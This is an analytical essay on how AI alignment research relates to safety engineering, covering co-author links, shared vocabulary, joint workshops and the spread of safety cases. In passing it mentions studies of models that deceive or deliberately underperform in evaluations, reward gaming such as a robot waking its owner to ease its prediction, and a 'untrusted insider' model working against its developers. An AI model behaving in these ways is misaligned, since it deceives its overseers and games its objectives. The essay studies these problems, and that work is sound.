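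In a 2020 paper, Ward and Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at York, set out a template for arguing that a machine-learning model in a safety-critical system is interpretable enough. In his guidance for York, Ward treats interpretability as one way to provide assurance and says the need for it varies. On some projects, engineers may have to explain an accident afterwards for legal reasons, while on others no accident is acceptable and they need to predict what the model will do.

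His later papers are about alignment. *Honesty is the best policy* (2023), which he wrote with Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt for NeurIPS, formally defines deception and uses the results to reduce it in reinforcement learning agents and language models. In 2025 he had a paper at ICLR on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and another at ICML on drawing out a model's hidden abilities. His dblp page lists nothing from a safety-engineering venue after 2020. A study of papers from 2021 onward would therefore count him only as an alignment researcher.

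Habli has published mainly on the engineering side. *A Pattern for Arguing the Assurance of Machine Learning* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019), which he co-authored, presents a template for assuring medical diagnosis systems and appeared at SafeComp's main conference. The survey by Askarpour and colleagues cites a 2018 SafeComp workshop paper by Bragg and Habli on what "acceptably safe" means for reinforcement learning. Habli also co-authored *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at a workshop of AAAI, an AI conference. A count based on venue would therefore make him a bridge author, but a count based on topic might not, because all three papers are about assurance or acceptable safety.

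A single joint paper can shorten the chains of coauthors that connect many researchers. Picardi has written with Habli, Habli with Ward, and Ward with Everitt, so Picardi and Everitt are at most three links apart.

John McDermid, also at York, has connected the fields partly by editing, which co-authorship networks don't record. He co-edited the proceedings of two workshops on AI safety at AI conferences, in 2020 and 2022. The 2022 volume includes an alignment paper, *A causal perspective on AI deception in games* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022). McDermid has also written for both audiences. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid, Habli and colleagues, 2022) deals with the difficulty of applying established assurance methods to machine learning. He is also listed as an author of the International AI Safety Report of January 2025,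 alongside prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In a co-authorship network, that report would link him directly to dozens of people, although he may have worked closely with only a few.

Ward, Habli and McDermid all have ties to York, so their work may reflect one unusually outward-looking group rather than regular contact between the fields. Their work in both fields was also already known, so these three examples can't be used to estimate how common such careers are.

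Kush Varshney of IBM has brought ideas from safety engineering into machine learning, though no paper of his at a safety-engineering venue has been confirmed. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as reducing both the risk of harmful events and the uncertainty from not knowing their probabilities. Standard training minimises average error, which suits a news website with billions of clicks better than medical diagnosis, where the training data may not resemble the patients and a single error can kill.

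He took four general strategies from engineering and looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning:

- Inherently safe design removes a hazard altogether, as when an airship does without hydrogen. In machine learning, this could mean using models that people can interpret and dropping inputs that do not cause the outcome.
- Safety reserves leave a margin, as in a beam that can carry more than its expected load. The counterpart is to choose a model by how far it could fall short of the best possible model under the worst plausible conditions.
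- Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops working, like an electrical circuit with a fuse. A model can decline to give a prediction it is unsure of and pass the case to a person.
- Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits and warnings. Varshney's examples for machine learning include clearer software interfaces and open data.

A count of shared authors would miss this kind of contact, and also researchers who learn from the other field by reading. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) surveyed articles on safety cases for alignment and found that every one drew on safety-critical methods or literature in some form. Their authors could do this without publishing at SafeComp or working with a safety engineer.

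Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has criticised how AI researchers use safety terms, is harder to classify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges her feedback but does not list her as an author, so her contribution would not appear in co-authorship data. Its authors do include Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark, who are prominent in debates about AI risk, and specialists in formal verification such as Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett. Four authors say a key cause of the paper was the Bletchley summit on AI safety, where they recognised how similar their research agendas were. Whether the collaboration counts as contact with safety engineering depends on whether formal verification is classed as part of that field.

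## Shared words and different meanings

Alignment researchers and safety engineers share much of their vocabulary, including "safety", "robustness", "verification" and "assurance". Software can easily count how often each field uses a word, but it is much harder to tell whether both fields mean the same thing by it. Nobody appears to have measured how far apart these two vocabularies are, although researchers studying other fields have developed several suitable methods.

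### Comparing word frequencies

Dias, Gerlach and colleagues (2017), in *Using text analysis to quantify the similarity and evolution of scientific disciplines*, compared the language of 225 specialties, such as applied mathematics, using the abstracts of about 20 million papers from 1991 to 2014. They removed very common words like "the", kept the 20,000 most frequent remaining words and calculated each word's share of each specialty's text.

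Dias and colleagues base their distance on how varied the words in a text are, measured as the chance that two words drawn at random from it are different. If two fields use words at different frequencies, a mixture of their texts is more varied than the two texts are on average, and the size of the increase gives the distance. It runs from 0 for fields with identical word frequencies to 1 for fields with no words in common. They chose this measure partly because it is less distorted by rare words and growing collections than older measures are. That would help with SafeComp, which publishes far less text than NeurIPS.

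Two rankings of all pairs of specialties, one by how similar their language is and one by how much they cite each other, had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Fields that cite each other a lot therefore tend to use similar words, but there are enough exceptions that an analyst can't replace a citation study with a word count.

Analysts often use log-odds to find which words cause the distance between the two fields, because a single distance doesn't show this. In an invented example, "hazard" appears 300 times in 100,000 words of safety engineering and 10 times in 100,000 words of alignment research. The odds that a word is "hazard" are about 30 times as high in the engineering text, so its value is the natural logarithm of 30, or about 3.4. Words with large positive values are typical of safety engineering, words with large negative values are typical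 of alignment research, and words near zero are about equally common in both.

A rare word can get an extreme value by chance. If a product name appears three times in one corpus and never in the other, the ratio is infinite. Analysts can correct for this by adding a small number to every count and dividing the resulting log-odds by its standard error. Adding 0.5 gives the product name a log-odds of about 1.9, which is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, while "hazard" is almost 11. One long paper that repeats a word hundreds of times can still make the word look typical of a whole field, so it also helps to count how many papers contain it.

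### How well one field's words serve readers in another

The distance Dias and colleagues use is the same in both directions, but an engineer may find alignment papers harder to read than an alignment researcher finds engineering papers. In *Finding Cultural Holes*, Vilhena, Foster and colleagues (2014) used information theory to measure how efficiently people in one field can communicate with people in another. They sorted papers from JSTOR, an archive of academic journals, into fields by their citations and counted phrases in the full texts.

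Yang, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain the measure in *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* with a writer from one field and a reader from another. Each has a codebook that turns words into strings of ones and zeros, with short codes for words common in their own field and long codes for rare ones. The best code length for a word is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the word's share of the text. A word that makes up half the text gets a 1-bit code, and one that makes up a tenth gets about 3.3 bits. If the writer has to use the reader's codebook, the message gets longer because some of the writer's common words have long codes in it.

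efficiency = average code length with the writer's codebook ÷ average code length with the reader's codebook

Yang and colleagues call this ratio a distance, but it equals 1 when both fields use words equally often and falls as they diverge. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance in the usual sense:

distance from A to B = 1 − [Σ p log₂(1/p) ÷ Σ p log₂(1/q)]

Here p is a word's share of the text in the writer's field (A), q is its share of the text in the reader's field (B), and Σ is the sum over all words.

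Suppose each field uses only two words, "model" and "system". In this invented example, safety engineers use each word half the time, while alignment researchers use "model" 90% of the time and "system" 10%.

| | Engineer writing for an alignment researcher | Alignment researcher writing for an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per word, writer's codebook | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Bits per word, reader's codebook | 1.74 | 1.00 |
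| Efficiency | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Distance | 0.42 | 0.53 |

As a share of the message, the distance is greater when the alignment researcher is writing. That researcher's text is so repetitive that it needs only 0.47 bits per word, and using the engineer's codebook adds 0.53, which more than doubles the length. The number of extra bits is larger when the engineer is writing, at 0.74 per word. The symmetric measure used by Dias and colleagues gives 0.24 for the same two fields.

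The distance is infinite if the reader's field never uses one of the writer's words, because the code for that word would be infinitely long. Specialist terms like "fail-safe" would often cause this problem. Analysts avoid it by giving every word a small minimum frequency, but the minimum they choose affects the result. If alignment researchers never wrote "system", a minimum of 1% would put the distance from engineer to alignment researcher at 0.70, and a minimum of 0.01% would put it at 0.85.

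The results also depend on whether a study counts single words or phrases. Yang and colleagues counted single words in abstracts, which would split "safety case" into two ordinary words that both fields use. Counting phrases, as Vilhena and colleagues did, would keep it as one distinctive term.

Vilhena and colleagues found that communication was less efficient between fields that were further apart in citations, but how quickly it declined with distance varied between fields. Jargon divided the ecological sciences sharply, while the social sciences were relatively integrated. So even if alignment researchers and safety engineers rarely cite each other, they may not struggle to read each other's papers.

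### Words in context

Frequency counts ignore meaning, so they understate the distance between the fields in some cases and overstate it in others. If both fields use "assurance" equally often, the word adds nothing to the measured distance, even if they mean different things by it. The "safe screening rules" in machine learning are an extreme case, since they share only a word with safety engineering. But if the fields use different names for the same idea, the measured distance rises even though they agree. The total distance doesn't show which error is larger.

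Term co-occurrence maps partly account for context. Software links any two terms that appear in the same abstract and groups terms with many links between them into clusters. If engineers mostly used "assurance" alongside "evidence" and "argument", and alignment researchers mostly used it alongside "interpretability" and "monitoring", an analyst could infer that the meanings differ. This requires a separate map for each field, because a joint map would show "assurance" as a single point linked to all four terms, which would make the fields look connected.

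Embeddings, which Kirchner and colleagues used to compare forum posts with papers, can be used to match similar content written in different words. Analysts usually compare two embeddings by the angle between them, with a score of 1 if they point in the same direction. The score means little by itself, because almost any two papers about computing have something in common. The useful result is the gap between mixed pairs and pairs from the same field. For example, if pairs of alignment papers scored 0.60 on average, pairs of safety-engineering papers 0.58 and mixed pairs 0.50, the gap would be about 0.09. Even this gap could have several causes, such as engineers writing about trains and alignment researchers writing about chatbots.

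Word sense induction software groups sentences that contain a given word by the words around it. An analyst could mix 200 sentences containing "assurance" from each field and see whether the software separates them by field. If it did, someone would still have to read a sample to check that the word's meaning differs, and not just the topics of the sentences.

Yang and colleagues noted that ambiguous words and synonyms weaken measures based on text, so they compared fields by the figures in their papers, using about 5 million figures from arXiv. The resulting distances had a correlation of 0.71 with citation-based distances and 0.53 with text-based ones. Figures could help to find methods that alignment research and safety engineering share under different names, because a fault tree, for example, looks much the same whatever its authors call it. But the method needs access to the full papers,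 which is easier to get for alignment research than for conferences whose papers are not freely available.

### One word, two meanings

Comparing definitions directly is quicker for a few important terms. In machine learning, Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) divides safety research into specification, robustness and assurance. The workshop was meant to unite people working on near-term and long-term safety, but only five of its 35 papers were about long-term safety or value alignment. Her terms therefore reflect machine-learning safety in general more than alignment.

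On the engineering side, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines the main safety terms for AI developers, and Mohseni and colleagues summarise what engineering standards require.

| Term | Machine-learning and alignment research | Safety engineering | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as quoted in *What Is AI Safety?*: reducing unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design | Khlaaf: preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in an undesirable or harmful way | Partial. Engineers also include harm from a system that works as intended. |
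| Risk | Mohseni and colleagues: a model's prediction error | Khlaaf: the probability and severity of a hazard becoming reality | Poor. An error rate leaves out how much harm each error does. |
| Specification | Krakovna: defining the purpose of the system | Mohseni and colleagues: a description of the software that engineers document and review | Partial. A learning system may get its purpose from data or human feedback. |
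| Robustness | Krakovna: designing a system to withstand perturbations | Mohseni and colleagues: coping with natural changes within the intended operating conditions | Fairly close, but engineers usually treat deliberate attacks as a security matter. |
| Verification | Krakovna: a topic within robustness | Mohseni and colleagues: checking the design and implementation, including how much of the code the tests cover | Partial. Engineers check much more than resistance to perturbations. |
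| Assurance | Krakovna: monitoring and controlling what a system does | Khlaaf: building confidence that a system has addressed its safety risks | Poor. Monitoring can provide evidence for confidence but is a different thing. |
| Monitoring | *What Is AI Safety?*: screening a deployed model's inputs and outputs | Mohseni and colleagues: detecting hardware errors and software crashes while a system runs | Close in purpose, but the methods differ. |

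Some of the definitions in the engineering column come from Mohseni and colleagues, who work at the chip company NVIDIA and the University of Texas at Austin and describe the standards from a machine-learning point of view. A full glossary would take its definitions directly from the standards.

Assurance may be the most misleading of these terms, because either meaning can fit the same sentence. "The model has strong assurance" could mean that people can watch and interrupt the model, or that there is good evidence the model is safe. Krakovna's assurance category contains interpretability, monitoring, privacy and interruptibility. A safety engineer would probably see interruptibility as part of the system's design and would then want assurance that the off switch works.

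Machine learning and safety engineering measure risk differently. Suppose that two programs for reading medical scans are each wrong 1% of the time. In the machine-learning sense, their risk is the same. But if one program's mistakes send healthy patients for an unnecessary second scan while the other's leave cancers undetected, a safety engineer would rate the second program as far riskier. Khlaaf gives an example of such a rating for the hazard that a language model writes biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. She rates the severity as "critical" and puts the likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in ten.

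"Verification" can give a false impression of how much has been checked. According to Mohseni and colleagues, coding guidelines for safety-critical software require engineers to remove code that can never run. Depending on how critical the software is, tests may also have to run every statement or every branch. A neural network has no comparable branches, and fully proving that it behaves correctly takes too much computation to be feasible for images or video. Researchers may therefore call a network "verified" when they have proved only a narrow property of it.

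Safety engineers also don't always agree on what "error" and "fault" mean. Khlaaf follows an international standard in which an error, such as a programmer's mistake, appears as a fault in the software, and the fault can then cause a failure. In dependability research, the order is usually that a fault causes an error, which can lead to a failure. Khlaaf acknowledges that standards differ on these terms. Anyone comparing "error" in alignment papers with "error" in engineering papers would first have to choose which engineering definition to use.

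### Related ideas with different names

Alignment researchers speak of specification gaming when a system does well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Krakovna summarises a paper by Krueger and colleagues in which a household robot has to predict whether its owner will want coffee, and could make the prediction easier by waking the owner early. A safety engineer might say that the requirements were incomplete, since nobody had written down that the robot must let its owner sleep. Researchers who study adversarial attacks could instead say, as panellists at the workshop suggested, that a system that games its reward has found an adversarial example, an input that fools the reward function.

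"Specification gaming" and "incomplete requirements" are related but not synonymous, and a word count would miss the connection. Ordinary software doesn't search for gaps in its requirements, and a gap may stay harmless until some unusual event exposes it. A system in training tries many behaviours and repeats the ones that score well, so it tends to find gaps. An engineer might respond by adding the missing requirement, whereas alignment researchers often assume that there will always be another gap and look for ways of training or choosing actions that make gaps less dangerous.

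One such method is quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Ryan Carey tested it in three standard environments, which he modified so that the reward the agent saw differed from the one its designers cared about. Krakovna reports that the quantilizing agent avoided gaming the reward and did better on the true reward than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent or one that imitated examples. A safety engineer who searched only for papers on incomplete requirements would not find this work.

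### A map of terms as evidence of continuity

The claim that AI safety continues older safety engineering rests partly on vocabulary. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms occur together in the 383 papers they reviewed, most of which they had found through Web of Science and Scopus. They counted each term once per paper and kept terms that appeared in at least ten papers and passed a relevance filter. The terms formed four clusters, and they compare each cluster with an older field.

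| Cluster | Main subjects | Older field |
|---|---|---|
| Motivations and concerns (the largest) | Trust, accountability, safety assurance and effects on people and society | Safety in areas such as aviation and medicine |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Controlling agents under constraints in uncertain environments | Control theory and systems engineering |
| Supervised learning | Accuracy, generalisation and robustness to noise | Reliability engineering |
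| Adversarial attacks and defence | Protecting deep neural networks from misleading inputs | Cybersecurity |

The map alone can't support Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's claim that AI safety is an extension of older safety practice, because it contains no corpus of safety-engineering papers. It shows which terms AI safety researchers use together, and the pair supplied the comparisons with older fields themselves. Some of these comparisons are loose. Reliability engineers study, among other things, how long parts work before they fail, which is different from how accurately a program classifies noisy images. The supervised learning cluster could be linked to statistics just as easily.

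Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's choice of papers also affected the map. Their search terms favoured work on robustness, and they excluded papers that contributed only to a very specific application. Safety engineers usually judge a system for a given use in a given setting, so this exclusion may have removed some of the best examples of contact between the fields. The map could therefore understate the continuity as well as overstate it.

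Calling one field an "extension" of the other is partly a historical claim. Shared terms can't establish it, because people in unconnected fields may arrive at similar words when they face similar problems. A historian would look instead for citations, shared authors or shared teachers.

An analyst could get better evidence by mapping alignment and safety-engineering abstracts together, with equal numbers from each. If the fields overlap, many clusters should contain terms from both. The map would also need a comparison group, such as papers on recommending films, because words like "model", "data" and "accuracy" would link almost any two areas of computing. The overlap between alignment and safety engineering would support the claim of continuity only if it were clearly larger than the overlap with film recommendation.

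### Meeting requirements and being safe

Khlaaf argues that AI researchers' use of "safety" hides a serious mistake. Under a widely used definition of value alignment, designers should be able to assure that an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values for as long as it operates. She compares this with what engineers call a system requirement, a statement of what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' intent or needs. Since intent and needs depend on subjective human values, she concludes that value alignment is one type of system requirement.

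Safety is a separate matter, because a system can do what its stakeholders wanted and still hurt someone. In Khlaaf's example, one system requirement for a self-driving car is that it gets into the correct lane for an upcoming turn. Under a safety requirement derived from this, the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force anyone driving at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reached its lane by cutting in front of lorries would meet the system requirement but not the safety one.

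Khlaaf argues that AI developers have been able to "abdicate safety" by presenting a system that meets its intent as a safe one. She thinks someone would still have to assess the risks even if designers specified better values, such as avoiding harm, because complex systems fail in unknown ways.

Alignment researchers could reply that human values already include the safety of other drivers. On that view, the car that cuts in is misaligned as well as unsafe. Krakovna's "specification" category, for example, includes work on side effects, the harm a system does while completing its task. Khlaaf's objection therefore applies most clearly to narrow definitions of alignment, such as doing what the developer intends. Her idea of safety also involves values, because somebody has to set the limit at 2 metres per second squared and decide which harms are "critical".

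Her point about risk assessment still holds after this reply. The AI agent in DeepMind's power grid example isn't trying to cause harm but still overloads a line. Good goals are not enough to make such a system safe, and an engineer would want evidence about what information it has and what happens when it is wrong. Definitions can't settle whether the confusion over terms has led developers to skip this work. One would have to compare what different teams did before releasing their systems.

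Khlaaf finds the same problem with borrowed methods. Some AI researchers have adopted failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and the effects of each failure. The method suits hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers know roughly how often. Software failures come from the design, so there may be no meaningful failure rate to measure. A list of faulty parts can also miss failures caused by how the parts interact. Khlaaf attributes such mistakes to a lack of contact between the communities and to knowledge that practitioners never state. A paper that misapplied the method would still use many engineering terms, so any word count would place it close to safety engineering.

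She also distinguishes between safety, which protects a system's surroundings from the system, and security, which protects the system from attackers in its surroundings. Misalignment is hard to place in either category because a model that works against its developers, as in the "untrusted insider" case that DeepMind plans for, is both the source of the harm and the attacker. Both the established terms and the way AI researchers use them may need to change.

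### What an engineering definition leaves out

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini count a project as AI safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They contrast this with an "engineering conception", under which a project counts only if it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and analysing their risks. Under either definition, they would include work on adversarial attacks and unusual inputs, which they see as a way to improve reliability, and work on misspecified rewards, which they see as hazard identification and analysis.

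The engineering conception would leave out several other kinds of work. One is the theoretical argument that intelligent agents with very different goals would all have reasons to gather resources, which could bring them into conflict with people. Others include estimates of how likely such outcomes are, philosophical work on which values an AI system should follow, and proposals to license AI models based on the computing power used to train them.

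Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this would be harmful in practice as well as arbitrary. Funders might neglect research that didn't look like engineering, and policymakers might not consult the people who do it. A company could claim to take safety seriously while ignoring everything outside engineering. They are especially concerned about harm from AI systems that act on their own, which they say has no equivalent in traditional safety engineering.

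Some of these exclusions depend on a narrow view of engineering. Safety engineers produce much of the evidence that regulators use to license aircraft and nuclear plants, so licensing AI models is closer to the field than Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest. Engineers also look for hazards in systems not yet built. Asking what an advanced AI system might do to get resources could be an early step in that analysis, although an engineer would need much more detail about the system to estimate a risk. Philosophical work on values is harder to include, because safety engineers usually take as given which harms matter.

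Khlaaf and the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree that safety is about harm, but they disagree about alignment. Khlaaf says alignment should not be considered a subset of safety, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini include conceptual work on alignment in AI safety. Much of this disagreement comes from applying the word "safety" to different things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini classify research projects by what they try to achieve, while Khlaaf asks what would justify calling a particular system safe. A paper on how to give a model good values could be AI safety research by Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition and still provide none of the evidence Khlaaf would require before anyone used the model.

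## Joint workshops and the spread of safety cases

Since 2018, several small workshops have invited machine-learning researchers and safety engineers to discuss the safety of AI together. Their programmes give some idea of who takes part. The use of safety cases in both fields is another sign of contact, because engineers developed the idea and AI companies now write about safety cases for their own models.

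### WAISE, SafeAI and AISafety

| Workshop | Host conference | Earliest edition confirmed | Latest edition confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAISE | SafeComp | 2018 (its first) | 2026 (its ninth) |
| SafeAI | AAAI | 2019 | 2023 |
| AISafety | IJCAI | 2020 or earlier | 2024 |

WAISE, the International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, meets at an engineering conference, while the other two meet at AI conferences. The organisers of its first edition were Huascar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST, Orlando Avila-García of the technology company Atos, Rob Alexander of York and Andreas Theodorou of Bath. They recruited an unusually mixed steering committee that included Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy, who both write about the risks of advanced AI; Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI; and Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle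 safety. Steering committees can require very little work, however, so membership doesn't show that any of them presented a paper or even attended.

The organisers of the first WAISE asked programme committee members to pass the call for papers on to colleagues and mailing lists. One member, Jose Faria, sent it to a list for system safety specialists. Gleirscher sent the same list the call for SafeAI 2019 (*CfP*, 2018), so engineers also heard about this workshop at AAAI.

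WAISE's *Call for Contributions* (2022) listed safety engineering for AI-based systems, ethically aligned design, regulation and standards as topics. The 2024 call added the use of generative AI and large language models in engineering safety-critical systems. Here language models are tools for engineers, as they are in most SafeComp papers that name them in their titles. SafeComp scheduled the 2026 workshop for 22 September in Valencia.

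The SafeAI organisers wanted safety to be a design principle. In their call for the 2023 edition, held in Washington, they noted that people working on AI and safety face different levels of safety, ethical standards and degrees of liability. The AISafety organisers wrote more bluntly in 2024 that the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering are inadequate for increasingly autonomous AI systems that interact with people and the physical world. That claim could encourage safety engineers to adapt the old methods or AI researchers to ignore them.

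The SafeAI and AISafety workshops may both have ended. AAAI held its 2026 workshops in Singapore in January and IJCAI scheduled its own for August, but whether these included SafeAI or AISafety is unconfirmed.

Workshops at AI conferences seem to have attracted a better mix of authors than those at SAFECOMP. The IJCAI workshop papers surveyed by Askarpour and colleagues, which appear to come from AISafety, cover both alignment and assurance, and the 2022 proceedings that McDermid co-edited include alignment work. SAFECOMP hosted six workshops in 2025, including the eighth WAISE, and only one of the 41 known titles was about making a language model safer.

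Safety engineers may therefore go to AI conferences more readily than alignment researchers go to SafeComp. The evidence is only a handful of papers, and the ones from AI conferences are at least four years old. It is also unconfirmed whether any alignment researchers presented at WAISE in 2026.

### Newer meeting places

Dependability researchers have started other workshops on AI. The organisers of AI-SS, planned for the 2026 European Dependable Computing Conference, say they want to connect dependability and AI researchers. Their examples are healthcare, transport, energy and nuclear sites, where safety engineers already work. DSML, a workshop on dependable and secure machine learning, reached its ninth edition at DSN in 2026. Its organisers mention models that write code and make decisions on their own, which also concern alignment researchers.

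The *DAIES Workshop Tentative Program*, for a new SafeComp workshop on AI in embedded devices, begins with two papers on running AI models dependably. The third, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli, Kim Littler and Robert Palin, assesses the functional safety of language models in cars.

Some meetings include people from the AI companies. A programme from the Stanford Center for AI Safety features the center's co-director Mykel Kochenderfer, who co-wrote a 2026 textbook on validation. It also lists a talk by Dave Orr, who leads safeguards at Anthropic and used to direct engineering for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A co-authorship study would miss this kind of contact.

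### Safety case research before 2024

Engineers can start a safety case from a pattern, a template that keeps the structure of earlier successful arguments and leaves blanks for the details of the new system. Patterns also exist for other kinds of assurance case, such as those about security, reliability and ethics.

*A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 92 peer-reviewed papers on such patterns, published between January 2003 and October 2023. SafeComp published the most, with 26, followed by the ISSRE workshops with seven.

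Odu and colleagues also place SafeAI among the top nine venues and see this as a sign of continuing interest in assuring machine learning. But SafeAI published only two of the papers, which put it in the top nine because no more than nine venues published two or more. One is the 2020 work on assurance patterns by Picardi and colleagues, and the other is about medical systems that learn. A third paper, on how machine learning contributes to hazards, appears under AAAI itself and may also come from SafeAI.

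The joint workshops look more important among the papers on AI. Ten of the 92 titles mention AI, machine learning, neural networks or systems that learn, and all ten papers date from 2019 or later. Five appeared at SafeComp, four of them in workshop volumes that also contain the WAISE papers. Another three appeared at SafeAI and AAAI, so seven of the ten came from workshops or an AI conference. None of the 92 papers appeared at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

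Safety case researchers were not closely connected to each other either. Only 38 of the 192 authors had at least two papers on the list, and these 38 formed 11 groups with few links between them. The University of Pennsylvania team, for example, wrote mostly with each other. If different safety case teams seldom write together, a lack of joint papers between alignment researchers and safety engineers is weak evidence that either group is avoiding the other.

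Odu and colleagues excluded preprints and finished their search just before most of the relevant papers came out, so they could hardly have detected any interest from alignment researchers.

### The increase since 2024

A team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the University of Ottawa covered the later period in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They found 1,235 papers by searching four digital libraries and another 807 by following references from nine starting papers. They then followed the references of the 41 papers they had kept from the libraries. Screening and quality checks left 112 studies, collected in August 2025.

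The team report a sharp rise from 2024. Their list of studies shows how much of the rise comes from work on alignment or on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models.

| Year | Studies on the list | About frontier AI or alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 | 0 |
| 2024 | 26 | 7 |
| 2025, up to August | 28 | 7 |

Of the 54 studies from 2024 and 2025, 14 (about a quarter) are about frontier AI and alignment. Most of the others are by people who already worked on assurance or software engineering. At least eight are about using language models to write or check assurance cases, so some of the growth comes from engineers using a new tool.

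The two groups of papers also appeared in different places. SafeComp published 18 of the 112 studies, but none of the 14 on frontier AI or alignment. The list names no journal or conference for those 14. Eleven are arXiv preprints, and the others include a post on Anthropic's alignment blog and a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anyone who collected only peer-reviewed papers, as Odu and colleagues did, would conclude that alignment researchers had written nothing on safety cases.

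A few people wrote much of this work. Eight of the 14 have Buhl, Clymer or Irving as an author, and some have two of the three. Carmen Cârlan is the clearest link to engineering. She is one of the most prominent authors in the study by Odu and colleagues, has published on safety cases at SafeComp, and is the first author of a 2024 preprint on safety cases for frontier AI.

How the team chose papers affects these proportions. Six of their nine starting papers are about frontier AI, so following references was likely to lead them to more papers on that subject. Their rules also exclude workshop papers and "gray literature", a term that usually includes preprints and blog posts, yet the list contains all three.

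The published breakdown by type doesn't match the list either. The team report 35 arXiv preprints and 31 conference papers, but the list gives arXiv as the source of only 24 studies and names a conference or workshop for about 50. The team may have classified some papers by the version they downloaded. Depending on the count used, preprints make up between a fifth and a third of the studies.

### The method or only the word?

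AI researchers could adopt the term "safety case" without the engineering practice behind it. Engineers write a safety case for a given use in a given setting, which is hard to do for a general-purpose model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Development" includes training, and "deployment" ranges from offering access through a controlled interface to publishing the model itself. Once a model is published, anyone can adapt it for a new purpose, so the developer can specify almost nothing about the setting in which it will be used.

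Buhl and colleagues keep the engineering idea of acceptable risk. They use "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, which is close to what "acceptably safe" means in a traditional safety case. They also add types of argument for frontier AI, including that a model can't cause a particular harm.

Goemans and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. According to the CSIRO team, it uses claims–arguments–evidence, a notation associated with the safety consultancy Adelard. The writer splits the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, in this case mostly tests of what the model can do. The structure comes from engineering, but the evidence differs. An engineer can often show from the design of a braking system why a failure won't cause a crash, whereas a developer can only report that the model failed at a set of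 tasks. The argument also no longer holds once a later model succeeds at those tasks.

The 2024 preprint by Cârlan and colleagues adopts more of the method. They use "checkable safety arguments", also the subject of Cârlan's engineering doctorate, to link the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so that the developer can see when a change to the model has undermined a claim. Engineers have long had to update safety cases when a system changes, and AI developers face this problem more often because they retrain and adjust their models after release.

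The frontier AI papers are less complete than some of the engineering ones. Seven of their 14 titles contain "sketch", "sketches", "template", "example" or "towards". The engineering studies on the same list include safety cases for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians and for deploying an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. A full safety case is much harder to write for a general-purpose model, so the modest titles may reflect honesty more than a lack of effort. DeepMind has gone further with its safety case on scheming, which outsiders have reviewed.

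The use of engineering sources varies too. Every alignment article that Feakins, Habli and Phillip Morgan of York surveyed for *Clear, Compelling Arguments* drew on safety-critical work, so few of these researchers can have borrowed only the term "safety case". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on a different tradition, listing ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, among its influences. A company that follows a management standard may have well-run safety processes, but these don't amount to an argument that a particular model is safe.

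### Common weaknesses

The CSIRO team concluded that the claims–arguments–evidence structure is "widely adopted in form" but that people apply it very differently. They found three common weaknesses in the 112 studies.

- Many safety cases don't say clearly what level of risk is acceptable. A developer may claim that a new system is no worse than an old one, for instance, without showing that the old one was safe.
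- Many don't set standards for their evidence, such as whether someone independent produced it or whether others can reproduce it.
- At most 10% of the studies connect claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment.

Most of the 112 studies come from engineering, so these weaknesses can't simply be blamed on alignment researchers. The weaknesses show that sharing a notation is poor evidence that two groups share a method. Two safety cases could have identical diagrams even though one rests on independent testing against a fixed limit and the other on the developer's own impression.

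The team's own case study looks more like a quality check than a traditional safety case. They applied their template to an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. When the AI and a person reviewed the same bids, their results were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, which was slightly less often than for two people and below the team's limit of 5%. The team conclude that the government can safely adopt the system. But two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, and a safety engineer would first ask who could be harmed by a bad decision and how seriously.

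### One engineer's account

A systems safety engineer who also campaigns about the existential risk from advanced AI described both communities in 2026. The engineer works on autonomous machines, has designed safety cases and has attended police-led investigations of failures. In conversations with some AI organisations, the engineer met serious scepticism that systems safety methods would be any use to them.

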